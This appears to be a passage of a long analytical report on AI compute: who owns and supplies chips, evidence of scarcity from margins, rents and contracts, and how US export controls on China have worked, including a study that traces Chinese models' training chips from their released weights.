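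By that count, China has about 30% of the hubs, far more than its share of compute, because a small hub counts as much as a huge one. Capacity is a better measure of how much work a country's machines can do, but the number of hubs is more useful for seeing which countries have any machines within reach of their own police and courts. A government without any can ban an AI service or fine its provider, but it can't switch off the computers that run the service.

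The chips are also spread over more buildings than the publicity around giant data centres suggests. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 of the largest sites, built or under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. A government would therefore have to seize many more than 60 sites to control most of the world's compute. Three of the 60 or so sites are in China.

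### The supply chain

Fewer companies make chips than own them, and concentration generally increases further up the supply chain:

| Step | Leading firm | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML | The only maker |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Makes almost all AI compute |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Three suppliers |
| Packaging | TSMC | Also the main fabricator |
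| Chip design | Nvidia | 65.5% of compute shipped in late 2025 |
| Ownership | Google | About 25% |
| Use by AI developers | OpenAI | About 11% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. In chip design, MUFG puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at over 80%, while Voronoi puts it at 65.5%. The higher figure probably excludes chips such as TPUs, which Google made only for itself until recently.

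A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, or of the packaging that joins it to the processor, can hold up chip production even when everything else is plentiful. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out that counting finished chips doesn't reveal which component is short. Two chips can need very different amounts of memory and packaging. A customer refused by one memory maker could try the other two, though they might have nothing to sell during a shortage.

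ASML's monopoly seems to give it the greatest power to cut off the supply of chips, but it would be hard to use against a single company. If ASML stopped supplying TSMC, the machines already in TSMC's factories would keep working for a time, and the eventual shortage would hit every chip designer. TSMC could refuse one designer's orders, but that would still hurt all of that designer's customers. Nvidia can refuse a single buyer. It says that in June 2025 it stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. But a buyer refused by Nvidia might turn to AMD or rent someone else's chips. A cloud company can act fastest, since it can disconnect one customer in minutes, but that customer can look for another provider.

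Cutting off an owner's supply of new chips reduces its share of the world's compute before its existing chips wear out, because the world's stock is growing so quickly. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, an owner with 25% of the world's compute that received no new chips would have about 8% after one year and 3% after two, even if all its old chips kept running.

Governments can cut off supply as broadly as a chokepoint company and target individual customers as precisely as a cloud company. An American licensing rule can cover every buyer of an Nvidia chip and still single out one nationality or firm. When the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, it essentially blocked shipments to the company from other American suppliers as well. The US government probably has the most usable power to deny access of any party in the chain, because it has authority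 over Nvidia, the largest chip owners, the leading developers and the territory where most of the chips are located. Taiwan has a different kind of power, because a halt to production there would hurt nearly everyone, including China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

### Whether concentration is rising

The hyperscalers' share of compute rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, but it may not keep rising. For most of 2025, cloud companies, not counting Meta, provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter to January 2026, the hyperscalers including Meta provided only slightly more than half, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia said other customers had led its growth.

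Use seems to be concentrating faster. Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later. Their total grew fourfold while the world's stock tripled, so their share of all chips sold would have risen from about 22% to 31%. The 2024 figures are shaky, though. Epoch AI calls its assumption about Google for that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

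If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could last. Once the two companies had taken over most of the chips used for other purposes, they could grow no faster than the chip industry, which already receives close to $1 trillion of investment a year.

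The developers are also starting to buy hardware. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". If this continues, the hyperscalers' share of chip ownership could fall while power becomes more concentrated, because a developer with its own chips doesn't depend on a cloud provider that could restrain it.

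In chip design, Google's growth has not clearly reduced Nvidia's dominance. Shipments of TPU compute doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But total chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend continued, TPUs made up about 22% of the compute shipped that quarter, the same share as in late 2025. Even a large switch from Nvidia to Google would do little to reduce TSMC's power, since both companies depend on it.

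None of these shares measures control directly. The five hyperscalers could deny compute to a customer only by acting together, and any one of them could profit by selling to that customer. Much of their capacity is under contract, so they can't freely use it themselves or give it to someone else. The counts can also overstate how fully a company owns its chips, because Epoch AI credits each technology company with chips that may partly belong to outside investors or that serve as collateral for loans. A lender that repossessed a data centre from a bankrupt owner would gain control of its chips without having appeared in any of these counts.

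## What prices and investment show about scarcity

If compute is scarce, the companies that sell it should earn high profits, rents should rise, and customers should have to queue or sign long contracts. These signs should fade once supply catches up with demand. Nearly all were still present in late 2026, although the world's stock of AI chips had roughly tripled in 2025.

### Profits

Nvidia's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after paying for the goods it sold. It has hardly changed in two years:

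| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from NVIDIA (2025), and the latest from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Revenue more than tripled. Over that time, competitors with plenty of chips to sell would normally have forced Nvidia to cut its prices. Only a small part of the margin pays for research. In the 2025 quarter, Nvidia kept 63% of its revenue after research and other running costs.

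At a margin of 74.8%, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs Nvidia about $7,600 to make. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the same chip would sell for about $15,000. Much of what people pay for compute therefore goes to Nvidia, and the companies that own the chips have to earn back the inflated price.

Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, this is because Nvidia is honouring prices it agreed before its components became more expensive, and it plans new prices next year to recover some of the cost. The fall is therefore not a sign that supply is catching up with demand. Memory makers seem to be taking a larger share of the income. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Micron's quarterly revenue rose by 379%.

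### Rents

Renting an H100 for an hour cost just under $2 in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. The figures are from the data company Silicon Data, as reported by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Over the same months, the hourly rent for a B200, a newer and faster chip, rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. The H100's rent rose proportionally more, as one would expect if customers who couldn't get the newest chips were taking whatever was available.

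The direction of rental prices is clearer than their level. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, so bulk discounts may explain part of the difference. Nebius, a specialist cloud company or "neocloud", had just raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

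The widely quoted percentages are even less reliable. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published rental data from a company called Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports from this data that H100 rents rose 35% in 2026, while a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%. The Russian report also says that rents rose by between 9% and 143%, depending on the chip. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents exceeded what normal depreciation would predict, so one of the two reports probably describes the data incorrectly.

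Rents also fell before they rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that H100 and B200 rents dropped to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, which alone could have suggested that the shortage was ending. Then demand surged as more people began using AI agents. OpenAI processed 6 billion tokens a minute for business customers and developers in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The same article reports that the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months that spring.

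### Queues, contracts and rationing

Customers have had to accept worse terms as well as higher prices. In late 2025, the AI cloud provider CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Cloud providers now often ask for up to 30% of a multiyear contract upfront, and sometimes for a guarantor too. The Wall Street Journal reported these changes on 9 October 2026 in an investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The investigation also reports that H100 rental prices on one-year contracts rose 60% in a year.

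Even customers with money have to wait for GPUs. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) describes delays of three to four months for startups and up to six months for Juspay, a payments company that wanted to spend more on GPUs but couldn't get them. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* points out that the largest companies avoid much of this wait by ordering from Nvidia years ahead.

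Long contracts are good evidence of scarcity now, but they may also mean that sellers doubt it will last. A cloud company that was sure rents would keep rising would prefer short contracts, because it could charge more at each renewal. A company that insists on three years makes the customer bear the risk that rents will fall. Sellers may also want long contracts simply because lenders like to see guaranteed income before they finance a data centre.

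AI developers ration compute among their own projects and customers. OpenAI dropped its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips for coding and business products, and Anthropic began limiting how much customers could use at peak hours. Each could have raised prices instead but was afraid of losing users to the other. Some people who would have paid more for compute therefore couldn't buy it, so market prices somewhat understate the shortage.

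Google has lost a leading researcher over its rationing of compute. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who worked on its Gemini models. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had given some of their compute to another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Hindustan Times also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation to help projects he considers important, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

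Compute is evidently not plentiful even inside Google, which owns a quarter of the world's total. Anthropic's chief executive asked Meta, another large owner, for capacity, and Meta decided not to provide any for now.

### What is in short supply

Statements collected in Tunguz's *what if we run out of capacity* show that the shortage has moved from one part of the supply chain to another. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs. By October, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was worried about having chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power. In February 2026, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai listed power, land and the supply chain as constraints.

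Memory had also become scarce. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had buyers for all its 2026 memory chips, and Micron said the same of its high-bandwidth memory that December. A year later, memory was still a major constraint. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. It also signed up new suppliers of packaging and substrates, the boards that chips are mounted on.

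Compute can stay scarce for a long time when its supply chain has several bottlenecks, because relieving one shortage exposes the next. Additional chips were worth little to Microsoft while it had nowhere to plug them in. The income from scarcity also shifts with the tightest bottleneck. Memory makers can raise their prices when it is memory, and owners of sites with grid connections can charge more for them when it is power.

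Estimates of when the shortage will end differ by several years. Juspay's co-founder said chips might become easier to buy within twelve months, but he feared that larger companies would by then have taken the power and data-centre space. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he knew of no relief before 2028. Bank of America's analysts expected demand for CoreWeave's services to exceed supply until at least 2029. Nvidia's purchase commitments peak at $203 billion in its next financial year and fall to $92 billion in the year after, though the drop probably reflects how far ahead suppliers take orders more than any forecast of demand.

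New data centres take years to build, and Hindustan Times reports that regulation and political opposition are slowing construction. More money can't shorten all of these delays.

### Chips as a wasting asset

How much of a chip's rent comes from scarcity depends on what its owner needs to charge to break even. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, investors want a 10% return, and customers use it 80% of the time, or 7,008 hours a year. If it earns the same rent throughout a life of *n* years, the rent per hour must be

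30,000 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−*n*) / 7,008

This comes to $1.72 an hour for a three-year life and $0.98 for a six-year life, not counting power, buildings and staff. An owner expecting three years of use would have had about 25 cents an hour left for those other costs at January's rent of just under $2, and about a dollar at October's $2.74.

The assumption of a steady rent is generous, though, because better chips keep arriving. If performance per dollar kept improving by about 60% a year, as it did between Nvidia's flagships of 2016 and 2022, and chips were plentiful, each year's new chips could do the same work for 37.5% less, and the rent for older ones would have to fall just as fast. The owner would then need to charge more at the start:

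| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rent | $1.72 | $0.98 |
| First-year rent, if rents fall 37.5% a year | $2.49 | $2.10 |

If rents fall, how long the chip lasts matters much less, because it earns most of its income early. By its sixth year it would earn only about 20 cents an hour. Electricity would cost about 11 cents an hour, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the roughly 1.35 kilowatts per GPU implied by the figures for Colossus 1. An old chip can therefore stop being worth running long before it breaks.

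Investors and cloud companies disagree about how quickly this happens. A company that spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip over six years records a $5,000 expense each year, while one that uses three years records $10,000. With a million chips, the longer period adds $5 billion to reported profit in each of the first three years. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the large cloud companies in late 2025 of understating depreciation in this way and called it fraud. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) notes that some companies, too, considered about three years the most accurate estimate.

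聯合新聞網 takes the rise in rents for old chips as evidence against Burry. The rise is good evidence that he was wrong about 2026, but it doesn't show how long chips stay valuable in normal conditions, because people will rent almost anything that works during a shortage. If chips became plentiful, rents for the oldest ones would probably fall first. Owners who signed fixed-price contracts a year or two ago also can't charge the higher rents until those contracts expire.

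A chip's unused hours are lost for good, whereas oil left in the ground for a year can still be sold afterwards. The oil's owner gives up a year's interest, and may gain if the price rises. In the three-year example with falling rents, the first year provides 53% of the present value of a chip's lifetime earnings. An owner who kept new chips idle for a year to put pressure on someone would therefore lose about half their value, unless a shortage kept later rents high. Renting them to a different customer would cost the owner much less.

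### Who is expected to buy it all

Companies are investing as though the shortage will last. Alphabet expects to spend up to $200 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Hyperscalers paid Nvidia $60 billion in the quarter to October, 71% more than a year earlier. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases worth $161 billion with the chip designer Broadcom. It describes the $63 billion financing of a chip sale between the two companies as the largest AI debt deal ever.

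In November 2026, however, Altman publicly warned of a possible future surplus of chips. He argued that chipmakers are each planning for large orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, who will not buy everything that all of them produce. He also said that supply was still behind demand in the short term. Amprazis (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that he had already given the warning to about 50 heads of Samsung companies at a private meeting on 31 October.

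OpenAI's plans involve several chip suppliers. Nvidia says OpenAI has committed to 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by 2030, more than six times what it had at the end of 2025. AMD names it as a customer, Broadcom is helping it make its own chip, and the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects it to seek about 12 million of Google's TPUs in 2028 and 2029. Kuo expects Anthropic to seek another 14 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. Together, these two orders would make up around four-fifths or more of the TPUs he expects Google to ship in those years. All of these plans may be genuine, but several suppliers would lose sales at the same time if OpenAI's income disappointed.

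OpenAI's own plans have changed a great deal. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* put its planned infrastructure spending through 2030 at $600 billion, less than half of what it had originally promised. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* gives a later projection of about $750 billion. It would be a mistake to dismiss Altman's warning as a bargaining tactic. He negotiates with chipmakers and might get better terms if they worried about finding other customers, but a buyer who feared a shortage would usually want them to build more.

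Samsung replied that it saw no bubble and pointed out that neoclouds make up only 8% of the market. That figure is reassuring about neoclouds, the customers most likely to run out of money, but it doesn't address Altman's concern that suppliers were counting the largest customers more than once.

Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because Nvidia helps some of its customers pay. It has provided $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI. Fakti.bg reports an estimate that about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year could come from AI companies it backs. If those companies can't earn enough from their own users, Nvidia could lose both the sales and the money it has put at risk.

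Some neoclouds are already under financial strain. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 and made a loss, and its shares had fallen by a third since January. IREN's net debt rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its shares lost 42% in a month. Both companies borrowed heavily to buy expensive chips, and they need rents to stay high for years. Investors seem less confident than they were that this will happen. But chip rents are still rising, so the companies' difficulties don't mean that compute is already plentiful.

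There is little evidence of unused capacity. Hindustan Times reports that some companies reserve more capacity than they need in case they can't get it later, and that startups whose products failed to take off have had to resell the surplus. Such hoarding makes a shortage look worse than it is and could end suddenly if companies stopped expecting one. Altman has complained that memory in personal computers sits unused 95% of the time while data centres need it, but OpenAI would benefit if people rented its models instead of running their own.

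### From a boom to an automated economy

The present shortage resembles the one in Korinek and Suh's model, where early owners of compute earn high returns until supply catches up. Market data suggest this period can last for years, because rents rose in 2026 despite the huge increase in supply the year before. The data can't show that the shortage will last indefinitely, since every company in the supply chain is trying to expand.

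Full automation could begin with a much worse shortage. If an H100 could replace someone paid $30 an hour, employers would gain by renting one at anything below $30, and they would bid the price far above the current $3. Current rents suggest that no such replacement is available at scale. For some jobs, compute is still far too expensive. The founder of an Indian robotics company told Kawale and Srivastav that running a robot the way language models run today could cost $2–3 million a year, compared with $230,000 for people to cover the same three shifts. With performance per dollar improving by 60% a year, the robot would match that cost in about five years, unless scarcity kept the savings from reaching customers.

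Automation would also make supply easier to expand, because machines that could do any job could build chip factories and power stations. This might remove much of the delay that now keeps rents high. Towns could still refuse data centres, however, so some of the income from scarcity might go to whoever grants permission to build.

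## Export controls on China as a test

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. Chinese researchers can still read the same papers and use much of the same software as their American competitors, so the restrictions resemble a natural experiment on the effect of compute. If compute decides who leads in AI, the restrictions should have left China far behind.

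Export controls don't seem to have left Chinese AI developers far behind. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But this is evidence against the importance of compute only if Chinese developers lacked it, and they had several ways of getting it, some of them legal.

### What each rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. These were the main changes:

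| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China |
| October 2023 | The limits cover more chips, more countries and Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licence requirement |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China |
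| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | It agrees to sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Reuters describes the 2023 rule as a response to chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the original limits. The rule also stopped exporters from sending chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it didn't specify whether this covered a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the world's top ten importers of advanced AI chips. BIS now maintains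 that the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals, but lawyers consider this contestable.

The diffusion rule would have put countries into tiers and covered the weights of some AI models as well as chips, but it never took effect. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the H20 reversals took only three months.

The H200 decision was a bigger change. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the US government takes 25% of the proceeds and that officials have been able to review applications case by case since January 2026. Reuters reports that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so these approvals covered nearly as much compute as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

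Chinese regulators then blocked much of it. The Indian Express reports that they withheld approval for large-scale imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to October 2026, which would be only $4,000 per chip if there were 600,000. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or the number is too high.

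On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these AI chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Ending these sales cost Nvidia little, since they had provided only 2% of that quarter's revenue. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before, returned later that month. On 30 November, Nvidia announced stricter checks on its foreign customers and said it trusted the authorities to decide which chips it could export, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). It did not announce that shipments would resume.

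### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) said that the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles, and 12 million units is the performance of about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate together are counted as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over linked buildings.

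Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent company. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, said the four Asian countries had been hubs for renting or rerouting chips. He was less sure why Brazil was on the list, but suggested the reason might be its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business.

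The rule has two obvious gaps. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent compute in Virginia. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos people see, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a chip is ranking videos or training a language model. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the known rented capacity, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance.

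### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's stock of chips differ by a factor of more than three:

| Estimate | What it counts | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own | about 1 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.7 |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | All supply, including rented chips | 1.7 |
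| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | All supply, including rented chips | about 6 |

This report cites the figure by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as given in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site. ChinaTalk doesn't give a total, but it estimates that chips rented abroad equal about 1.2 million H100s, which is roughly a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. This implies a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.6 million are in large clusters.

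ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress give similar estimates of the share of China's compute that is rented, between a fifth and a quarter, but ChinaTalk puts the amount at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and the Institute for Progress at only 390,000. The lower figure looks doubtful because, by ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI data, sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, though not all of that capacity necessarily went to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk's model also has problems. It put the rented share at more than a third in April, and ChinaTalk asks readers to treat the numbers as illustrative.

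China has far less compute than the United States. If the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, as Liang's figures on the largest data centres imply, China had between 4% and 14% of the total.

The chips that China can buy legally are also slower. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that relaxing the rules around the start of 2026 shrank the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. It also finds that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a 23.6-fold gap is about six and a half years of progress and a 3.54-fold gap is about two and a half.

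This conversion is only rough, and a gap between chips is not the same as a gap between countries, because a buyer of slower chips can use more of them, though this takes more electricity and more time to move data between chips. The figures are most useful for showing how much the strength of the export controls changed within a few months. Simply comparing China before and after 2022 would average over very different policies.

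Published figures are less informative about China's own chips. The 2022 controls also restricted the machines and technology for making them. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei now expects to finish its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next large model on Huawei chips. But finishing a design early doesn't show how many chips Huawei's manufacturers can produce. ChinaTalk finds that domestic chips tend to be in much smaller clusters than rented ones, which makes them less useful for training.

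Some Chinese-designed chips also come from factories abroad. Until November, foreign chipmakers could certify for themselves that a Chinese customer's design didn't need a licence. The new rule narrows this option, and ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have started pausing shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu. If those shipments included many data-centre chips, part of China's apparent self-sufficiency depended on Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers.

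### How the chips got through

Court cases suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is at least plausible. In March 2026, according to Reuters, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Smugglers can ship whole servers through intermediary companies in other countries. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but he acknowledged to a Senate committee in December 2026 that it had happened.

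The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company on the US trade blacklist. ChinaTalk says it has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says it provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Huang told the senators that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after someone blocked inspections of some shipments, but that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. The Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

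Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips matters less for judging the experiment than it does in court. A company in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, and officials did little to stop it from renting them to Chinese customers. Those customers could have used the compute even if every chip stayed at its declared location.

Renting has been popular with the biggest Chinese companies. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without deciding on them. ChinaTalk estimates that approving them would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

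Companies also kept using chips they had bought while the rules allowed it. DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed that they used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China until the 2023 rule covered it. Moonshot reported using it for a model released in January 2026, more than two years after that rule. Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, so the first years after 2022 are a poor guide to what a lasting shortage would do.

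Distillation also gets around the controls, because none of the chip rules restrict it. A Chinese developer that trains its model on the outputs of an American one benefits from American compute without having or renting any of it.

### Identifying the chips from the models

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that several leading Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. His Unemployment Labs study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, relies only on model weights the developers had released.

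The method depends on how software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers before training. A formula generates these numbers, and it always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. The GPU divides the work of filling in the weights among its processor cores, so the number of cores determines where each value goes. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores. Among its newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

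Training changes most of a model's weights but leaves some almost untouched, such as those for rare symbols that may never appear in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that would reproduce these values. In a search that large, the best match expected by chance would be about 8 standard deviations from an ordinary result. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations away.

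The matches pointed to Blackwell for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash, all released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper, as did the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun.

He also tested the results on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the other eight. An H100 reproduced none of the rows. With the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed to do so.

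This is very strong evidence about which kind of chip created the starting weights. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, though that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%. The exact matches on real chips don't depend on that test, and anyone with the published weights and a rented GPU can reproduce them.

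The evidence that Blackwell chips did the training is weaker. As DePue acknowledges, a developer could in principle create the starting weights, which takes a tiny fraction of the work, on one machine and train on others. It would normally have no reason to, because the training program creates the weights when it starts. DePue also considered whether someone could have set up AMD chips to produce the same pattern. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, there is little reason for anyone to do it. AMD's chips are also under export control, so this explanation wouldn't mean the developers had relied on permitted hardware.

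The study can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. The White House has separately said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand. That supports DePue's result and suggests renting chips abroad more than smuggling them into China, at least for this model.

DePue estimates that training Kimi K3 took 2,000–3,000 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, and that the other four runs he examined took 500–2,500 each. These estimates are uncertain. The Russian article gives 4,500 for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for all five runs, but the best estimates on Unemployment Labs' page now total 6,600–9,250. The same arithmetic applied to DeepSeek-V3 gives 2,000–2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

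If a Blackwell GPU counts as two or three H100s, Kimi K3's cluster was equivalent to 4,000–9,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent, and about 0.6–1.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips. Export controls could therefore keep out the great majority of restricted chips and still not prevent a Chinese developer from training a model near the frontier. But it is much harder to smuggle or secretly rent enough chips to run thousands of experiments and serve millions of customers.

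This makes the low limit in the November rule easier to understand. A data centre at the limit could offer a Chinese customer the equivalent of about 300 Blackwell GPUs, and training a model like Kimi K3 on them would take more than a year.

### How far behind the controls put China

The Blackwell finding only partly explains why the lag of Chinese models is so short. The four-month lag is an average for January to May 2026, and the first of the Blackwell models came out only in April, so Chinese developers stayed fairly close while using mostly Hopper chips. Some of those Hopper chips may have been restricted too, as the fingerprint can't distinguish a permitted H800 from a smuggled H100.

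ChinaTalk estimates how long the new rule will delay China's large clusters in reaching a given amount of compute. Each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The headline estimate of six months therefore corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of that compute.

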